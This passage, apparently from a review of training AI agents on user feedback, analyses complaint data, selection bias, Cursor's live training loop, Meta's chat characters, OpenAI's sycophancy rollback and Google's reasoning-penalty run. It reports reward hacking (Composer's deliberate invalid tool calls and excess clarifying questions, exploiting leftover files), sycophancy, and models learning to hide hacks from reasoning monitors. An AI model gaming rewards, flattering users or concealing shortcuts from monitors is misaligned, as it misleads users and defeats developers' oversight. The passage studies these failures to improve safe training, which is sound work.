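The researchers also tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about in WildChat, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short human-written questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 with the complaints and 6.38 without. On WildBench, which has longer requests from real users, it scored 23.4 with them and 28.0 without. One possible reason for the lower score is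 that training on wishes users had left out of their original requests made the model follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is how researchers judge the results. They took 1,000 real answers that had drawn complaints and had two models revise each one with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The judge seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

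This weakens the evidence against feedback, because Liu and colleagues also relied on models as judges. But the new figures are weak too, because "resolved" means that a model thought the revision did what the user had asked, which is easier for a reviser who has read the request. When people checked these verdicts, agreement was only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence is firmer for errors that researchers planted in good answers, where agreement was 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of those errors with feedback and 86.3% without. So the title overstates the result, since the model fixed most of the errors unaided, but users' complaints did help with the rest.

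A true complaint can still be a bad label for a shared reward model, because it may apply only to the user who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and only 48% qualified. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the complaint is useful for serving that person, but a shared reward model should not be trained to favor vegan recipes for everyone who asks for pasta.

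Filtering is the usual way to handle noise. In Jin's experiments, training on unfiltered rewrites raised the win rate by 2.5 points, while training on rewrites filtered with a reward model raised it by 23.4. But a reward model used as a filter may discard correct complaints about faults it can't detect, which are the complaints recalibration needs.

### Who reacts, and who stays silent

Even perfectly labelled reactions come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, of which 900 succeed and 100 fail. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond, the log contains 9 approvals and 10 complaints, an approval rate of 47%. Dividing each count by its response rate restores the true figure:

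$$\frac{9/0.01}{9/0.01+10/0.10}=\frac{900}{900+100}=90\%$$

Suppose a new version halves the complaints without fixing any failure, perhaps because it describes its work more confidently. Raw approval rises to 9 out of 14, or 64%. Under the old weights, the 5 complaints count as 50 failures, which gives an estimated success rate of 95%, although the true rate is still 90%. A developer who trusted either figure would keep the new version.

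The response rates can't be worked out from the log alone. If 500 tasks had succeeded and 500 had failed, and users had responded to 1.8% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the log would also contain 9 approvals and 10 complaints. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) ran into this problem in simulations that treated GPT-4's ratings as the truth. The raw approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic and started with rough estimates of the response rates was off by 4 to 13 points, while versions without those estimates were off by 22 to 33. The paper also cites a deployed system with 34% raw approval and an estimated true quality of 83%.

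The two cases above would produce identical feedback, so someone has to measure the necessary rates separately, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can estimate them from the feedback. Checking 200 random tasks would estimate a 90% success rate to within about 4 percentage points, regardless of which users responded, and would show how often users reacted to successes and failures. Developers would need to repeat the check for each new version of the agent.

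*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be learned from whether users copy an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual chat, even when they like it, so a missing copy is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction with a factual answer. The method therefore estimates both the chance that the user is satisfied and the chance that a satisfied user would copy. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, an answer that wasn't copied still has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or 74%, of having satisfied the user, so treating it as a failure would usually be wrong.

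Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. The log alone can't confirm those probabilities, because it records only how often people copy. A 24% copy rate could mean that 30% of users were satisfied and 80% of those copied, or that 80% were satisfied and 30% of those copied. They tested the method on simulated reactions, so it still needs a test on real users whose satisfaction has been measured independently.

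### Training on what users keep

Users can influence training even if no developer collects their feedback. They post good answers online, add working code to their projects and throw away the rest. Developers may then train the next model on the outputs that users kept. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has written down.

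The proof starts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, which changes the agent's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

If the reward $R$ is 1 for an output that someone keeps and 0 for any other, only the kept outputs contribute to the policy gradient. The gradient is the average direction that makes those outputs more likely, multiplied by the share of outputs kept. Ordinary training to imitate the kept outputs moves the parameters in the same direction. A second proof covers outputs from earlier models, which are weighted differently.

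The effect builds up over releases. Suppose users keep an answer $y$ with probability $k(y)$, and each new model exactly reproduces the mix of answers that users kept from the last one. Then

$$\pi_{n+1}(y\mid x)\propto k(y)\,\pi_n(y\mid x)$$

This is the earlier solution for the trained agent with $r/\beta=\log k$ and the previous agent as the reference. If users keep 40% of confident but wrong reports and 20% of honest reports of failure, the odds of a confident report double with each release. If the two kinds are equally common at first, confident but wrong reports make up 67% of the total after one release and 97% after five.

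Corrêa and colleagues replaced users with a program that kept only valid solutions to planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Qwen3 4B initially solved 52 of 1,000 puzzles on average. After five rounds of training, it solved 154 with this selection and 79 without, even though selection left only 356 training examples in the last round, compared with 4,017 without it. The program selected for correctness, whereas real users may keep whatever is convincing or agreeable. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the reward implicit in users' choices could work against a model's safety training. Developers also have no separate reward model to inspect or recalibrate, so they would have to control which outputs enter the training data.

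### Reactions that no log contains

A log records how a user reacted to the answer they got, but choosing between two versions of an agent requires knowing how the same user would have reacted to a different answer. Suppose users complain about 29% of long answers and 12% of short ones. Shorter answers look better, but the agent may write long answers mainly for hard questions:

| | Complaints about long answers | Complaints about short answers |
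|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 35% | 45% |
| Easy questions | 5% | 8% |
| All questions | 29% | 12% |

Here 80% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones respond to hard questions. Long answers draw fewer complaints on both hard and easy questions, so a reward model that learned to prefer short answers would make the agent worse. Developers can correct for difficulty if they have recorded it, but not for a difference between users that they don't know about.

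Reweighting old reactions towards a new agent's answers, as Ackermann and colleagues did with comparisons, requires probabilities that WildChat does not include. Many studies instead generate an alternative answer and have a model predict whether the user would prefer it to the original, but that prediction is not a human reaction.

Silence at the end of a conversation is just as hard to interpret, because the user may have finished the job or given up. In Jin's analysis, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were users trying again and giving feedback, presumably because most satisfied users had already left. Developers need an A/B test to find out whether a different answer would have kept the others from struggling or leaving.

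## Live tests in coding and chat products

An A/B test can collect the user reactions that a log lacks. Cursor and Meta have both published results from such tests on agents that they repeatedly retrained on data from real use.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding sessions, but as Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that a session is simulated, and that it behaves differently in training and in production.

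Cursor therefore also trains the agent on its users' sessions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, and software converts what the users did into rewards. The developers then update the agent's parameters and run a set of tests on the new version. If it is not significantly worse than the old one, they release it and start again. A cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

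Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, one of the release tests. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers, whose requests are often short and vague. The median request is 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public benchmarks. Cursor separately tests how the agent handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question.

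Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. A team that releases a version every five hours could ship 33 in a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the last, each comparison would probably miss the drop, but the agent would be about 3% worse by the end of the week. Developers can catch this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't report the sample size, test length or margin of error. If 10% of replies normally drew a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% fall would be statistically significant with about 70,000 independent replies per group. Cursor could probably collect that many quickly, since its edit-suggestion feature alone handled over 400 million requests a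 day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Users may have complained less partly because they waited less. The loop also trains on reactions such as keeping an edit or complaining, so the test shows that training changed those reactions but does not show that the code was better.

The earlier results for edit suggestions are easier to interpret. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that retraining reduced the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. This implies that users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

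### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During live training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Those examples never received a negative reward, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets −1. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt gets −0.4 on average, while an attempt with a broken tool call is discarded and has no effect on training. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of the agent's actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely, even without being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

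In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. This behavior was harder to correct because asking is often right, and penalizing every question would push the agent to guess what people meant.

A reward rule can balance acting against holding back. In Cursor's edit suggestions, for example, the reward favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Because of a quirk, Composer's reward never stopped favouring questions over edits, and the rate of editing fell steeply. The developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but they haven't published the new rule. A stable rate doesn't show that Composer now asks in the right cases.

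### When a hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder to get away with, because real users want to get things done. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", but this is true only of hacks that a user or a monitor notices. A broken tool call can leave a task visibly unfinished, and the fall in editing affected a number the developers were already tracking.

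Code with a hidden defect might trigger neither kind of warning. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to fix most of the planted defects. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, before many defects would cause trouble, so the loop could count a defective edit as a success.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the agent better by definition. This argument can't show that users will expose reward hacking, because reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want.

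Cursor's later experience makes a stronger case for monitors. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the agent found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. There were no users to report these hacks, and the developers found both with automated monitoring tools.

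It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. SpaceXAI bought Cursor and in July 2026 released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). By 30 November, Cursor had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Neither the Composer 2.5 announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions live training on users. However, the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 Cursor talk describes people's interactions with the agent as the central source of product feedback for training.

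Grok 4.7's training focused on problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues expected longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of Meta's chat characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Their main reward came from annotators' preferences, and models that predicted users' behaviour had only a supporting role. They found that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

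The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the version before. The table shows two of the most successful versions and the one that did not improve.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
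|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose half the users chat for 10 minutes a week and half for 30, for an average of 20. If a new version drives away everyone in the first group, depth rises to 30 although nobody chats more. Breadth would fall, so the two need to be read together. Versions 11 and 14 improved both.

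Some of these gains came from image features rather than the feedback loop. In version 9, letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10 began adding images that users had not requested, which contributed to a further 2.1% rise.

A separate A/B test gives cleaner evidence on the effect of fresh data. The team trained two copies of the same agent, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Because the test varied the prompts and not the reward model, it doesn't show how much users gain from refitting the reward model.

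The reason for refitting is that the September reward model, as described earlier, lost about 15 points of accuracy within a month. Accuracy on all the batches together rose from 65.2% with that model to 74.6% with the December one, and accuracy on judgements from live chats rose from 57.3% to 65.0%. Later models had trained on more of those batches, which explains at least some of the rise. Old and new judgements did not conflict, which Nie and colleagues attribute to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible.

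### How version 12 failed

Before each release, the team calculated the win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred the new agent's replies to the old one's. One reward model was trained on users' conversations and another on internal test chats. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65% on user traffic. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, so the internal model preferred the old version. In its A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, which is the same overoptimisation seen in simulations.

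Nie and colleagues concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Elsewhere they describe keeping them below 70%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement improved again. But the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis, which had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Because there was only one failure and the team made several changes at once, the exact figure is little more than a rule of thumb.

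A ceiling could also block a version that people actually prefer 75% of the time. And it limits each step but not the total distance, like a KL penalty whose reference is updated every round. If eight successive versions each beat their predecessor 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the eighth would beat the original 96% of the time.

The disagreement between the two reward models was probably the more useful warning. Meta trained its two models on different conversations, so they were less likely to share mistakes than the pair that Bai and colleagues trained on halves of the same data.

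### Emojis, stock phrases and the wrong language

The team also tracked stylistic artefacts, surface features such as length, lists, emojis and stock phrases. They compared how often each feature appeared in the replies that annotators preferred and in those they rejected. They made the same comparison between replies that the reward model selected for training and those it discarded, and they measured these features in the agent's own replies after each stage of training. If emojis are much more common among preferred replies, developers can rebalance the data before the agent learns to use emojis to raise its score.

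Correcting the reward model does not always correct the agent. In one experiment, researchers removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that the agent imitates the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and that training can amplify this. They therefore began cleaning the training prompts as well. Using a program to remove repetitive phrases and broken formatting from the training data and prompts reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

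In another case, an agent replied in the wrong language partly because the reward model favoured English replies to people who wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this bias, and trained the agent on examples based on its failures with users. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. This is an example of successful recalibration, although the report does not separate the effect of the new comparisons from that of the training examples.

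### Why user signals stayed in a supporting role

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model. They still judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

| What users do | What a model trained on it may learn |
|---|---|
| Ignore an early clarifying question, then give a thumbs-up to the final answer | To prefer long answers over questions |
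| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common | To reward flattery |
| React more positively in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
| React to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the earlier turns more than the latest reply |

The way a company converts users' reactions into rewards affects how often a model asks clarifying questions. Composer's reward encouraged too many, while a reward based on thumbs-up would have encouraged too few.

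Meta's team ended up using these two predictions only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the agent to imitate the best ones. This optimizes the agent less strongly for the predicted reactions than reinforcement learning does, because the agent doesn't keep generating new replies to raise them.

### Training on hearts

Another Meta team, Han and colleagues, had already tried optimising a user signal more directly. They trained their classifier on a million messages from Meta's assistant, including 100,000 that had received a heart. Hearts were a hundred times as common in the training data as in real use, so the raw predictions would be far too high, but this doesn't affect which reply scores highest.

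The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. However, people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and stay longer, so training an agent to collect hearts may not keep more users.

Across ten versions of the assistant that the team had not trained to get hearts, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. An agent trained on the classifier's scores is harder to evaluate this way, because it can learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

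Han and colleagues trained three agents that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three agents, and each agent received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
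| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 19% to 37% with the higher weight and 1% to 19% with the lower weight. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the team assigned users to the groups, and one person's messages tend to get similar reactions. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the smaller gain may not be statistically significant.

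The most heavily trained agent sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If the extra goodbyes also drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points gained. Both heart-trained agents also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Most of the gain probably came from the other changes, especially a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

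A cheerful tone is harder to judge than a needless goodbye. Some users may prefer it, but the classifier was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it could reward a wrong answer for being cheerful. The team limited the problem by trying several weights and comparing the results. For future work, they suggest the stricter rule of optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would make training less likely to favour friendly answers over useful ones, as long as the helpfulness model is reliable.

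### Longer tests outside chat

Other companies have tested feedback loops with more concrete signals. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning updates based on clicks consistently raised the click-through rate. Clicks are easy to measure but are weak evidence of whether the shopper found a suitable product.

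*SalesLoop* (2026) reports a much longer test of a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff. Over 160 days, the system raised the number of sales by 4.7% in one Chinese province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). The loop was slower to take effect in the first province, so a one-week test there might have found nothing. The system also has less room for feedback gaming than a chatbot, because it only decides whom staff should contact and the feedback depends on whether that person buys.

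Live tests are less common than the literature suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report results only from simulators or historical data. It also gives an example of why live measurement matters, in which a live metric worsened by 0.5% when YouTube loosened a limit on how heavily its system could reweight old data.

### What A/B tests can miss

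Random assignment lets developers attribute a difference between two groups to the new version. Without it, Meta might have judged version 12 a success because of its high reward-model score. But the result covers only the outcomes the company measures during the test.

Engagement is an unreliable measure of welfare, because people may spend more time with a chat character if they enjoy it, if it flatters them or if they find it hard to stop. Satisfaction can mislead too. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, two assistants had almost the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. A ChatGPT update in 2025 did well in OpenAI's A/B tests, but the company soon withdrew it for sycophancy. Developers who care about welfare have to measure it separately, for example by asking people weeks later whether the advice worked.

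One-week tests can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a new version makes each user chat 5% more but drives away an extra 1% of users every week. Total use is 4% higher after one week, no higher after five and 14% lower after twenty. A company that tests for a week would release this version, and might then release several more like it.

Meta's series of tests has a related limit. Each test compared a new version with the one before, so the series didn't directly measure the combined effect of all the updates. Overall engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues note that model updates were not the only cause. A company could measure the combined effect by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for months. Such a group is even more useful with a five-hour cycle, because no version lasts long enough for a week-long test.

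Averages also hide harm to small groups of users unless developers examine those groups separately. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, for example, the agent learned to harm 2% of users.

Companies choose which results to publish. Meta reported a failed version and Cursor reported two reward hacks, which makes their accounts more credible, but outsiders can't tell what else they measured. If a new version has no effect and a company tracks 20 unrelated metrics, on average one will show a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level. Readers could judge a published gain better if the company had named its main metrics and the length of the test in advance.

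## Two developers' accounts of feedback that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The company had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. In October 2026, Google described a different failure, in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts taught it to stop mentioning them.

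### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

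Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. This quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How small changes can add up

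OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users.

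Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 0.4. If the two answers were equally common before training and the KL coefficient is 0.2, the solution for the trained agent gives these results:

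| Changes included | Margin for the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.6 | 5% |
| Two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

A developer who tested the changes separately would see each change raise flattering answers to 5%, and might accept that in exchange for some other benefit. Only a test of the combined update would show the jump to 73%. OpenAI tested the combined update, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

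The company gave another reason in its first statement. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People in the shopping experiment also gave an assistant good ratings before learning how its advice had turned out.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the update trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence that such a reward can do harm, because it varied only the weight on hearts. Experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots also make OpenAI's explanation plausible.

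### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI put the update through offline tests, safety tests, a small A/B test and hands-on testing by experts. The offline tests used fixed datasets to measure skills such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people who use the model in good faith. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of its release process.

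The A/B test had a more basic weakness. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on thumbs ratings had taught the model to please people at the expense of their interests, more thumbs-up in the test would have looked like success.

The expert testers were experienced model designers who talked to each new version, a step OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, though staff had discussed that risk before, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these vague doubts and the good test results, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests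 and A/B tests over the experts.

A few testers' doubts can be informative, though there are reasonable arguments for overruling them. The testers may simply dislike a new style that most users prefer, and a company that stopped every release when someone felt uneasy would release very little. But suppose 5% of updates that pass the other tests have a serious behaviour problem, and testers express doubts about 60% of those and 15% of the sound ones. A doubt then raises the chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 17%. The update is probably still fine, but a delay of a few days is a small harm compared with the risk of giving 500 million people a model with a serious problem.

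A delay also gives the company time to design a specific test for the doubt. For example, testers who disliked the tone could have checked whether the model praised bad plans as warmly as good ones. Meta had a similar warning with version 12 of its chat characters, when its two reward models disagreed.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it measured next

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. It later promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

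A sycophancy test would probably have caught behaviour as obvious as the April update's, but in simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed agents that targeted only a few users. Measuring long-term satisfaction would capture some regrets that an immediate rating misses, but it could still reward an agent for making people dependent on it.

OpenAI published its first detailed results on sycophancy in the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. For GPT-5, researchers graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a training reward. On the offline test, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

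The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The live figures were preliminary, and OpenAI gave only the relative fall. A 69% reduction could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as the training reward. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid the forms of flattery the grader recognised. Ratings from people who had not helped design the grader would be a better check.

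Users still influenced the model's personality. A forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes an announcement that OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer after people complained that it was too formal. The model would now say things like "Good question", and the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The forum user complained that "Great question!" had started to appear where it hadn't before. Users can have good reasons to want a friendlier model, but it is difficult to respond to them without also rewarding empty praise.

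OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts have since helped the company with a related problem, improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that replies that fell short of the desired behaviour decreased by 65–80%. This brings in expert judgement earlier, when deciding what a good reply looks like, instead of relying on testers to notice a problem just before release.

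A later release gives some idea of how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy but reports tests in which simulated users tried to draw the model into harmful conversations. In the self-harm test, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the update anyway, noting that live tests had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

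This seems inconsistent with the promise that a bad result could block a release even if A/B tests looked good. Unlike in 2025, though, the live tests checked for bad replies instead of relying on what users liked, and the offline test was deliberately difficult, so its failure rates are much higher than those in normal use. The new model also did better on the offline test than the May 2026 version, which failed 14.8% of the time.

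How reassuring the live result is depends on the size of the test, which OpenAI didn't report. If one in 100,000 of the old model's replies were a bad reply about self-harm, a test with a million replies per group would include about 10 of them on average. A new model that gave bad replies three times as often would produce about 30, which is a clear difference. One that gave them only 30% more often would produce about 13, and chance could easily hide that difference.

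### When a penalty taught a model to keep quiet

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

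To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. It searched the solutions for features associated with reward hacking, and the reasoning for hacking-related terms. It also measured the share of hacks that were silent, meaning the reasoning never mentioned them.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Solution features associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
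| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that were silent | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking had apparently risen by a quarter, but a developer who looked only at the terms in the reasoning would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

The 61% figure doesn't mean the model committed 61% fewer open hacks. If the solution features rose in line with the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model must therefore have used fewer hacking-related terms when it mentioned a hack, or at other times, such as when it considered a shortcut and rejected it.

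This kind of penalty favours hacks that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, a successful hack earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning the hack is 0.8. A hack the model mentions earns 0.2, which is less than honest work, as the developers intended. But a hack it doesn't mention still earns 1. Some hacks happen to go unmentioned, and training makes those more common. The penalty for detected tampering in the apple-collecting experiment failed for much the same reason.

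Google also had a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In a similar run, done after the developers had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, since a model may hack more during training simply because hacking is rewarded. The evidence also comes from one small run and one comparable run, which may have differed in other ways. Features associated with hacking can also appear in honest solutions.

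The size of the effect may vary between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make it easier for Gemini models to learn to leave things out.

OpenAI had warned of this problem in 2025. Its researchers found that penalising suspicious reasoning could help when training pressure was light, but that under enough pressure, models learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on that work, concludes that developers should never train on the method they use to detect misbehaviour, because doing so teaches the model to defeat it. Dragan and Popa cite Google's run as an example of why the company does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning.

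The same thing could happen in a recalibration loop even without an explicit penalty. Suppose annotators see an agent's reasoning and give lower ratings when it admits to guessing a price or skipping a test. A reward model fitted to those ratings will score such admissions lower, and an agent trained on it can raise its score by leaving them out. The next batch of ratings would improve even if the agent guessed just as often. Developers can avoid this by hiding the reasoning from both the annotators and the reward model, and using it only for monitoring.

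When monitoring reveals a hack, developers can repair the task or scoring rule that rewarded it. But if they keep changing the training until the monitor stops finding hacks, they could end up selecting a model whose hacks the monitor misses. Occasional checks of the finished work by people or programs that don't rely on the model's reasoning would help detect this.

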